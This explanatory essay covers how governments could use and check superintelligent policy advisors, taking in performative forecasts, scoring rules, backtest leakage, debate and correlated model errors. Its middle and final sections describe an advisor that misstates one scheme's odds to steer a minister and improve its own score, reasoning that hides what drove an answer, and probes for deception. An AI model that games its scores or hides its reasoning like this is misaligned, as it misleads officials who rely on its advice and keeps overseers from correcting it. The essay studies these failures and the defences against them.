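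More intelligence should help with complex cluelessness, because much of it comes from factual questions that people have studied badly. A superintelligence might work out what a falling death rate does to the birth rate, or whether foreign aid weakens governments. But it might also discover effects that nobody had considered, some good and some bad, and end up less certain than before. Part of the question about population is also ethical, since people disagree about whether creating an extra happy life is good in itself.

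### When influence on the far future survives

Whether distant effects should decide a policy depends largely on how long a deliberate change lasts. Tarsney built a model of this to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how we might affect the far future. In the model, someone tries to put the world into a better state and keep it there, but a later event may make that effort irrelevant. For example, a coup might overthrow a good constitution, or the country might have adopted a similar one anyway. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that the effort still matters after t years is e^(−rt).

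| Rate of such events (r) | Still matters after 100 years | Still matters after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% |

For a civilization that stays on Earth, the expected value of the effort is roughly p × v / r. Here p is how much the effort raises the chance of reaching the better state, and v is how much better that state is per year. (The formula is close unless r is so small that the Earth is likely to become uninhabitable first.)

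Tarsney used the model to compare spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He counted only benefits more than 1,000 years away for the first, and estimated that the second would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. With deliberately cautious figures for p and v, reducing extinction risk does more good only if r is below about one in 80 million per year, which seems unrealistically low. If people settle other stars, so that v grows over time, r only has to be below about one in 7,400 per year. If they stay on Earth but p and v have more optimistic values, a rate of 0.6% per year is low enough.

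So different reasonable guesses give completely different answers. Averaging them favours the far future, because a few of them imply astronomically large benefits. But Tarsney warns that the case for favouring the far future may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, and many people would refuse to base a decision on those.

He thinks that the main obstacle to influencing the far future is ignorance, not lack of power. Someone who knew the true chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. A superintelligence would know more of these chances than we do, so it could probably find more ways to make a lasting difference. It would still have to estimate the rate r, and history contains few examples of things built to last a thousand years that did. If an advisor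 recommends a policy mainly for its benefits after 2500, the minister should ask what rate it assumed and whether it would still recommend the policy if the rate were ten times higher.

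## When people respond to the policy and to the forecast

Firms and families change their behavior when they learn what a government plans or read a forecast of what will happen to them, whereas a storm is unaffected by its forecast. An advisor that ignores people's reactions can be wrong even if its data and its understanding of the past are perfect.

### The Lucas critique

Economists often estimate what a policy will do from relationships in past data, such as how much more firms invest when machines get cheaper. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that such relationships can fail when the policy changes, because they depend on what people expected at the time. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

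One of his examples was the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price when a firm buys a machine. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of American tax policies, including a 1962 credit, on the assumption that firms expected each change to last. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to expect the credit to end soon, so they buy now instead of later.

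Using Lucas's rates, suppose a $100 machine loses 15% of its value each year and the firm's capital costs 14% a year. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs $29, because the firm pays $114 including interest and has a machine worth $85 at the end. A permanent 10% credit lowers the purchase price to $90, but it also lowers the resale price by 10%, since buyers can get new machines at a discount. The yearly cost therefore falls only to $26.10. If the credit will be gone next year, the used machine is still worth $85, so the yearly cost falls to $17.60. Firms that expect credits to be introduced and removed repeatedly also have a reason to wait when there isn't one, which makes buying without a credit more expensive.

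| What firms expect | Yearly cost without the credit | Yearly cost with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The credit is permanent once introduced | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| On every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of capital firms want changes in proportion to the last column, so switching on a temporary credit has about 4.5 or 7 times the effect an economist would predict by treating it as permanent. Lucas thought the multiple would be somewhat smaller, but still large, if the model allowed for delays in investment.

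An AI trained on past investment figures could have the same problem and still forecast next quarter's investment very well. Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of his day's economic models, but argued that their success was no evidence that the models could compare policies. He made a similar point about inflation. In past data, output tended to rise when prices rose unexpectedly, because sellers mistook a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods. A government that aimed for permanently higher inflation would lose the extra output once sellers came to expect the inflation.

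The standard reply is that models should represent what people want and what constrains them, rather than how they behaved under earlier policies. The $17.60 above comes from a simple model of this kind. It assumes that firms want profits and calculates what they will do given prices, an interest rate and an expectation about next year, so it can be applied to a credit that no government has tried. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applied the idea to two existing models of the American economy, simulating different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations respond.

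Such a model still needs people's expectations as an input. Lucas thought economists could work out those expectations when a government follows an announced rule that everyone understands, but that no conceivable model could predict the response to a series of improvised, unannounced measures. That may be too pessimistic about a superintelligence, which could look for signs of firms' expectations in their orders, borrowing and share prices, but it couldn't discover expectations that firms hadn't formed yet. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

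In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman discusses a further difficulty. Lucas's own method is vulnerable to the Lucas critique, because people can try to predict changes in the government's rules as well as its actions under them. If everyone knows that the finance ministry adopts whatever its AI recommends, a firm with a similar AI can act before the ministry does. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choices too.

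Randomized trials don't fully avoid the Lucas critique either. Jobseekers in a two-year trial know the subsidy will end, so they may hurry to use it, as firms do with a temporary credit. How much expectations matter in practice is an empirical question, and Keynesian economists doubted that expectations explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

### Three correct forecasts of one bank run

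A forecast is self-affecting if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. If the published probability is high, more readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely.

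To see what this does to accuracy, let p be the probability the newspaper announces, and suppose that the resulting probability of a run is

f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³).

The numbers are invented, but the shape is plausible. The risk is 5% if the newspaper announces 0% and 95% if it announces 100%, and it rises fastest in between. The table also gives the expected Brier score (lower is better).

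| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5.1% | 0.049 |
| **5.9%** | **5.9%** | **0.056** |
| 20% | 14% | 0.126 |
| **50%** | **50%** | **0.250** |
| 80% | 86% | 0.126 |
| **94.1%** | **94.1%** | **0.056** |
| 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.049 |

The forecasts in bold are correct. If the newspaper announces 6%, the risk is 6%, and if it announces 94%, the risk is 94%. The 6% and 94% forecasts have the same expected score, so a reward for accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer 6%, which will probably save the bank. Announcing 50% is also correct, but it gets the worst score of any announcement.

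An AI that announces 1.4% gets the best expected score, even though it understates the risk by more than two-thirds. The announcement makes the outcome slightly more certain, and the gain from that outweighs the penalty for being wrong. Announcing 98.6% scores equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the announcement with the best expected score is almost never a correct one. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If the forecast's influence is limited, they can design scoring rules for yes-or-no questions that bring the best-scoring announcement as close as they like to a correct one. They prove that no rule can do this when there are more than two outcomes, such as no run, a run the bank survives, and a collapse.

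An advisor that follows only the evidence therefore can't decide which forecast to publish. Almost everyone would choose 6% over 94%, but that choice is a value judgment, and other cases are more controversial. If an election forecast draws voters to the leading candidate, there may be one correct forecast in which the government wins and another in which the opposition does. Readers may also stop believing a forecaster if they suspect it chooses its figures for their effect, and their reaction would then no longer follow the same curve.

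### Does a correct forecast always exist?

Some forecasts turn out wrong because people respond to them. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on the bridge, drivers may take the tunnel. In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this makes accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. A forecaster can adjust for people's reaction, but then people react to the adjusted forecast, which needs another adjustment, and so on.

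Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a correct forecast can exist even when people respond to it, as did Grunberg and Modigliani in *The Predictability of Social Events* the same year. For a single probability, this can be seen on a graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. A forecast is correct wherever the curve meets the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0, and ends on or below it, because none is above 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several things at once. *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani's later reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, presents their theorem as an answer to the problem of endless adjustments.

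The proof assumes continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. Government policies often break this assumption. Suppose a bank run is certain unless the finance ministry guarantees all deposits, and impossible if it does. The ministry will issue the guarantee as soon as the official forecast puts the chance of a run at 50% or more. Any forecast below 50% is then wrong because the run happens, and any forecast of 50% or more is wrong because the guarantee prevents it.

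Even when a correct forecast exists, the proof doesn't provide a way to find it. The forecaster would have to know how people respond to every possible announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole market economy and found that a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This is a problem for an advisor whose main appeal is that it can use all the available data.

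Perdomo shows that a forecaster doesn't need continuity if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. In the deposit example, it could announce 49.9% on half the occasions and 50% on the rest. Runs would then happen half the time, so its forecasts would match the outcomes on average. An algorithm can learn such forecasts from experience, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n cases. But depositors would learn almost nothing from these forecasts. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

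### Retraining on the results

When a model's forecasts become less accurate, its developers usually retrain it on newer data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens if the model itself is changing the data. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. Each new version of the model changes the data that the next version learns from.

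They call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the loss, the penalty for error that training minimizes. Its curvature is always at least γ, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. For a single probability and the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that moving the forecast by ten points must always move the true probability by less than ten.

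The bank-run example fails this condition. Near 50%, changing the announced risk by ten points changes the actual risk by more than 13. If the newspaper starts by announcing 45% and then keeps announcing the risk it has just observed, its forecasts fall to 43%, 41% and 38%, and eventually settle near 6%. If it starts at 55%, they settle near 94%. A small difference in the first forecast could therefore determine whether the banks survive. With the deposit guarantee at 50%, retraining makes the newspaper alternate forever between predicting a certain run and predicting none.

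A stable model can also be inaccurate. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the most accurate ones possible when forecasts have little influence. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the least accurate model.

Retraining is much more practical for some policies than for others. A traffic forecaster can use each morning's rush hour to retrain, but a central bank can't go through a dozen banking crises to find out where its forecasts settle.

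### Forecasts for rejected options

A policymaker can account for people's reactions by asking what would happen under each option, then choosing one. The central bank could privately ask its advisor how likely a run would be if it announced 6%, and how likely if it announced 94%. But as with any conditional forecast, the bank can't score the one for the announcement it doesn't make, and an advisor can exploit this.

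In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) explains the problem with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In a policy version of the example, a minister is choosing between two job schemes. Scheme A has a 50% chance of meeting its target and scheme B has a 25% chance. She will choose whichever scheme the advisor says is more likely to succeed, then score the advisor's forecast for that scheme.

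If the advisor is honest, the minister chooses A, and the advisor's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely says that A has only a 20% chance of success, she chooses B, and its honest forecast of 25% for B gets an expected score of about 0.19. The lie improves the advisor's score but halves the chance of success, and it goes undetected because nobody tries scheme A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honesty from a single advisor. The danger for governments is that an advisor may prefer policies with predictable results, even when those results are bad.

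This result is about incentives and doesn't show that current AI systems behave this way. Most of their forecasting scores come from questions whose answers they could hardly affect. But Hudson lists several ways the behaviour could arise even if nobody trains for it. A model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected score, or might apply what it learned from historical questions to a case it knows it can influence. Competition could also produce the behaviour, because ministries that keep renewing contracts with whichever advisor has the best record will tend to select advisors that steer them towards predictable policies.

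### Hiding forecasts or choosing at random

A government could remove the advisor's incentive to influence events by scoring only forecasts that nobody saw until the outcome was known. It would choose one forecast in twenty at random and seal it until then. The advisor wouldn't know which forecasts would be sealed. Steering the minister couldn't improve its score, because she would have made every scored decision without seeing the forecast.

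With this method, the government goes without advice in one decision out of twenty, which might be the one about a pandemic. A ministry that makes 200 such decisions a year would get only ten scored forecasts, and options that the minister would never choose on her own would still go unscored. The method also rewards the advisor for predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. If the bank's risk would be 20% without any announcement, the advisor should answer 20%. But in the example above, publishing that figure would lower the risk to 14%.

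Another remedy is for the minister to choose at random occasionally. According to Chen, Kash and Ruberry, strict incentives for honesty require the decision-maker to give every option some chance of being chosen. The lie about scheme A would then be risky, because the minister might try A anyway and find the advisor's forecast badly wrong. The chance can be small, but if she tries A one time in a thousand, its score must count a thousand times as much when she does.

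Choosing at random is quite practical for job schemes. A ministry can offer different schemes to different towns by lottery and learn about their effects as it does so. But it is a terrible way to decide whether to go to war. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to choosing a bad enough option at random, and may not know exactly how likely they would be to choose it. Very small probabilities would also require an enormous amount of training data.

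Chen and colleagues also consider asking the advisor for a recommendation instead of a set of forecasts. For a broad range of preferences, this can reveal the option the decision-maker would like best. Hudson notes that one version rewards the advisor according to how good the result is for the decision-maker, which requires her to state precisely how much she values each outcome. To do that for a carbon tax, a minister would first have to settle most of the argument about it. She also wouldn't get the probabilities, which she may want for other reasons.

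### Competing forecasters

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and score each one by how much it beats the others. In the simplest version, each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. The scores always add up to zero, so forecasters gain nothing by steering the minister towards a more predictable scheme, because that makes them all more accurate and leaves their relative positions the same.

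Suppose two advisors both know the true chances for schemes A and B, and the minister relies on the more favourable forecast for each scheme. If one advisor truthfully says 50% for A and the other says 20%, she chooses A. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25. Lower is better, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both say 20%, she chooses B and they tie, but either could have won by telling the truth about A. Exaggerating B's chances doesn't work either, because the minister would then choose B and the exaggerated forecast would be scored.

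Hudson proves that the minister gets her preferred option whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none could improve its score by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the true probabilities. Real advisors would have different information, and a minister with two conflicting forecasts might not want to ignore the less favourable one. With only two forecasters, she can average their forecasts instead, if her preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

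Hudson also tested the method on a small artificial problem with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. When models trained in the ordinary way could influence the decision, they became more accurate about the action the simulated user took but less accurate across all eight actions. The user's results soon stopped improving. Training models to compete prevented this, and it also corrected models that had already learned the fault. Hudson describes the setting as a toy environment and calls for tests on real data.

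The main drawback for a government is that it needs two comparable forecasters. Two copies of one model might be enough, and Hudson's experiments used pairs of predictions from a single model. But the theory assumes that forecasters care only about their scores. Two copies with the same unintended preference for one country's citizens might both give up some accuracy to get the policy they prefer.

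### A predictor without goals

Scoring rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy for an advisor that aims for a good score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes a Scientist AI designed to have no goals. If it worked as intended, it would give scheme A a 50% chance even though a dishonest forecast would score better. The design includes safeguards against goals that emerge unexpectedly during training. The paper also suggests using the Scientist AI as a guardrail around AI systems that act on their own, so a government might use it to check another advisor's plan before adopting it.

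Their paper sets out a research plan, and the hard part is making sure that a very capable system trained to predict has no goals. If governments choose between several such systems by their track records, competition could still favour those whose errors happen to steer events. A government would also have to phrase its questions carefully. "Will there be a run on the bank?" has three correct answers, because forecasts of 6%, 50% and 94% would each come true if announced. The government could instead ask "How likely is a run if we announce 6%?", which has one correct answer. The Scientist AI could tell the central bank about all three forecasts, but it would have no reason of its own to recommend 6%.

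## How to check advice that no human can judge directly

A government that builds a sea wall because of a forecast for 2076 can't wait until 2076 to find out whether the forecast was right. It may not be able to check the reasoning either, because a superintelligent advisor's argument could have a million steps or depend on economics that no economist has worked out yet.

An advisor can give bad advice through an honest mistake, when it reports its best estimate and that estimate is wrong, or through deception, when it reports something other than its best estimate. Governments have several ways to check for these faults without waiting fifty years to see a policy's effects, but most are better at catching one fault than the other.

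### Track records

The simplest substitute for direct judgment is to score the advisor on questions that resolve soon and assume that its skill carries over to long-term ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that forecasting research concentrates on short-term questions because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results.

One large test with human forecasters was discouraging. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They also answered nearer-term questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on the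 near-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. A government that wanted to know whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists would have learned nothing from their scores. (This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless over the long term, since nobody knows yet which group was right.)

Simple formulas also did well in that tournament, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Track records are generally a weak test of forecasts about rare events. Suppose one advisor puts the risk of a banking collapse at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The chance of twenty years without a collapse is 82% if the first is right and 54% if the second is, so twenty years without one would be only weak evidence for the first.

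For AI, good short-term forecasts can even be a bad sign for long-term ones. In the tests by Merrill and colleagues, the models that gave the best ranges at short horizons tended to give the worst at long ones, so a ministry that chose its advisor by short-term scores could easily have chosen a poor long-term forecaster.

A good record can also come from one lucky guess. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical forecaster in 2023 that thinks the next American presidential election is a toss-up, but picks a winner and answers every question about 2025 as if that candidate were in office. It has an even chance of scoring far better than an honest forecaster could, and otherwise it fails badly. Hundreds of correct answers about one administration's policies may therefore be little more evidence of skill than one correct answer about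 the election. If a government tests twenty advisors and hires the one with the best record, it may be choosing one that guessed this way and got lucky.

An advisor's track record is more useful when it includes forecasts of steps towards the long-range outcome. An advisor that predicts the sea level in 2076 should also predict it for 2030 and 2035, along with the rate at which particular ice sheets lose mass. If those forecasts fail, the government has good reason to doubt the one for 2076. The 2076 forecast could still fail even if the earlier ones are right, for example because an ice sheet collapses in 2060.

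### Backtests and leaks

In a backtest, researchers pick a date in the past and ask an AI to forecast what happened next. Because they already know the outcomes, they can score hundreds of forecasts overnight. The scores can be misleading, though, if the AI's training data includes those outcomes.

The most obvious leak is the training text, since text from 2025 probably includes the result of the 2024 election. Paleka and colleagues describe several less obvious ones. Many forecasting systems search the web, and search engines don't apply date limits reliably. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about American politics, although the date had no political meaning until 2021. One page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize that the committee didn't announce until October.

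The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. But if the question appears in a backtest in 2025, the answer must be no, because a backtest uses only questions whose outcomes are known, and she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers in this way.

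Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after that date. It proposes splitting the model's reasoning into separate claims, establishing when each became known, and basing the forecast only on those verified as known by that date.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a slight leak can greatly improve a score. Suppose that an AI would forecast h without the leak, the outcome is Y (1 or 0), and a half-remembered news story moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The squared error then falls from (h − Y)² to (1 − w)²(h − Y)². If the AI would have given a recession a 40% chance and the recession happened, its squared error would have been 0.36. A memory that moves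 the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the error by three quarters, to 0.09. The benefit is largest when the outcome was a surprise, and those are the cases in which a government would most like to know whether the AI has foresight.

Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training text ends than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after the training text ended, so none of the models could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still failed the check. Models legitimately know more about the months just after their training ends than about later ones, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can never distinguish this advantage from a leak.

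They suggest two ways to check for leaks. The first is to look for a sudden jump in the model's error at its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes stops at that date, so a jump suggests a leak. The second is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the test period. They used these methods on five models that had looked suspicious and found no significant leakage at the dates tested.

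Economic forecasts are especially hard to audit because there are so few of them. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) tested models that forecast the economy from central-bank statements. Modern models recalled outcomes that models trained only on earlier text couldn't have learned. But there was too little economic history for forecast accuracy to show whether memory had improved the scores by a few percent. The paper recommends giving the model only a date and checking whether it can still give the outcome. After correction for the number of tests, reading the statements added no skill to standard estimates such as the New York Fed's.

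### A cleaner backtest, and a longer one

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tried to block most of these leaks. They asked eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, a date after the models' main training text ended. The models could search about 20 million news pages saved before that date, and live web pages that another AI had screened for later information. The screening AI saw neither the question nor the answer, and withheld 16% of some 300,000 pages.

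On the study's scale, 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 50. The best model without any search, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 55.0, so the models probably hadn't memorized the outcomes. With search, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 58.4, and four others scored above 57. Astra's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of always answering 50%. Still, on the 54 questions that also had a betting market, the best three models scored slightly above the market. The saved news pages alone gave about four fifths of the improvement from searching, which suggests that leaks through the live web don't explain most of it.

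This is good evidence that a backtest can be mostly free of hindsight, though the researchers acknowledge that some questions were written with the outcomes visible. The test covers events only a few months ahead. To backtest a 50-year forecast, researchers would need a capable model trained without any information from the last 50 years.

Some researchers are now building models of this kind. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposed training a model on text up to 2019, then testing whether it could forecast the course of the pandemic as evidence came in. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman wanted to test whether an AI with the data of 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics.

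In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They then measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise in a model trained on even older text, but about equal surprise across all periods in a modern model.

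The language model talkie isn't an impressive forecaster. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads. But it is a small model trained on badly scanned books, so its failures are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could have foreseen in 1930. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany also got past its makers' filters.

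Better filters and larger models would make this test much more informative. It could then show that an AI's methods would have worked for predicting the twentieth century, including outcomes decades ahead. But the limit Shulman named for economic forecasts also applies here, because one good guess about the Depression could produce dozens of correct answers about the 1930s.

### Probabilities that can't all be right

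A minister can find some mistakes in an advisor's forecasts without knowing the subject or waiting for the outcome, by checking whether the probabilities are consistent. Suppose an advisor gives a 40% chance that the sea will rise by at least half a metre by 2076, and a 50% chance that it will rise by at least a metre. Any rise of at least a metre is also a rise of at least half a metre, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Because it is ten points higher, at least one of the two must be wrong by five points or more.

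Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, say that AI forecasters commonly make such errors because users ask related questions separately. They tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 on variants of each question, such as its opposite, whose probabilities had to be logically consistent. When they asked another language model to reconcile the answers, it removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they had trained to reconcile answers, which also read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed most of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9%.

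Forecasts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. An advisor could give the sea a 2% chance of rising at least half a metre and a 1% chance of rising at least a metre. Those forecasts are consistent but might be badly wrong. A consistency check can prove that a set of forecasts contains an error, but not that the set is correct.

A government can also check whether an advisor's forecasts are consistent over time. If an advisor expects that next year it will raise its estimate for 2076, it should raise the estimate now. An estimate that rises a little every year for fifteen years suggests that the advisor reacts too slowly to news, and the government can notice this decades before 2076.

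### Debate before a weaker judge

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose one says that a carbon tax will cut annual emissions by 20 million tonnes and the other says 5 million. The second attacks the weakest step in the first's argument, perhaps the assumption that a steelmaker will close two coal furnaces, and produces a contract that obliges the steelmaker to keep them running until 2040. The judge only has to read the contract, even if the full argument has a million steps.

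Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a story. They could read the whole story, but the judge could see only the parts of it that they quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the story or a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without the story or a debate.

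These are large gains, but a story contains passages that settle the question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer it had been assigned. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

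A dispute about 2076 has some of both. The steelmaker's contract is like a passage in a story, and a debate should bring it out. But the advisors may also disagree about how voters will react to forty years of rising fuel prices, and no document settles that. The judge would then have to decide which argument sounds better, and a superintelligence might be able to make either one sound better. Debate also relies on each debater to find the other's mistakes, so if both make the same false assumption about voters, neither will challenge it.

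### When rival advisors agree

Shulman hopes that advisors built separately by rivals will agree. If they do, a casual observer has a reason to believe their answer even if she can't follow any of the arguments. His proposal also relies on the makers being able to find each model's internal representation of what is true.

If AI systems built by competing companies give the same advice, that is strong evidence that the advice doesn't come from bias toward one of those companies. For example, if ChatGPT recommends a rule that benefits OpenAI, and competitors' systems recommend the same rule, bias toward OpenAI probably isn't the reason. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the rule is good, because the systems may share a mistake.

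Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. Suppose that N advisors each make errors with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two advisors' errors is ρ. The variance of the error in their average forecast is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the advisors' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0, and the average of ten advisors' estimates has a tenth of the variance of one advisor's estimate. If ρ is 0.8, the average has 0.8 + 0.2/10 = 82% of one advisor's variance. The table shows how much of one advisor's variance remains after averaging.

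| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 2 advisors | 10 advisors | 1,000 advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 82% | 80% |

If ten advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of their estimates is about as accurate as that of 1.2 independent advisors, and adding another 990 barely helps. This calculation also assumes that errors average out to zero. If every advisor underestimates the cost of a policy by $1 billion, their average will also be $1 billion too low.

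Shared errors also make the advisors look more reliable than they are. Suppose each advisor's estimate of the tax's effect has a typical error of 10 million tonnes. Two independent advisors would typically differ by about 14 million tonnes, so the minister would know to be careful. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would differ by only about 6 million tonnes, and she would probably take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

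Current models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This is a reason to doubt that ρ is close to zero, although the 60% isn't a value of ρ and nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of a policy's effects decades ahead.

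In the July 2026 backtest, the models' average error was larger than that of a 50% answer on 76 of the 287 questions, both with and without search. On 28 of those, no model did better than a 50% answer. Wang and colleagues traced some of the shared errors to the public record. For example, every box-office forecast made before one film opened was too high, and the models found those forecasts and repeated the mistake.

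Governments could reduce the correlation by giving the advisors different kinds of evidence, such as tax records for one and satellite images for another, and by keeping them from reading one another's forecasts. It would help less for rival parties to each train a system on the web, because the systems would still share most of their training text despite the parties' different politics. Levine and colleagues note that all modern models are closely related because they learned from the web, directly or through the output of other models.

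### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can check it for mistakes. In the hyperinflation test, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the possible currency reform but then made a forecast that didn't account for it. When Merrill and colleagues asked about these episodes directly, models identified the inflation crisis in 46 of 48 cases. The written reasoning therefore shows that the model had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, so a developer knows what to fix. Wang and colleagues found simpler errors in their models' research notes. One model applied an authoritative fact about one coin's production to a different coin.

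A model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. An official who read its reasoning would usually have found a plausible argument and no sign of what had changed the answer. The problem may be getting worse, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

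Researchers can also examine the patterns of numbers the model computes as it writes. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize one such pattern, such as the one that occurs when a model says something it represents as false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still considered its performance insufficient as a defence against deception.

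Even an accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose an advisor gives 100,000 answers a year and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 1,100 alarms, of which only 95 will be real. Officials who investigate a thousand false alarms may start to ignore the alarms altogether. Developers also have to train the probe on examples of deception, and examples from a present-day model may not resemble what happens inside a superintelligence.

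### Mistakes and lies

The probe would be most useful against the kind of lie Hudson describes, in which an advisor says a scheme has a 20% chance of success when its own estimate is 50%. The 50% estimate should exist somewhere inside the model. If the advisor had sincerely misjudged the scheme, a probe would have no second estimate to find.

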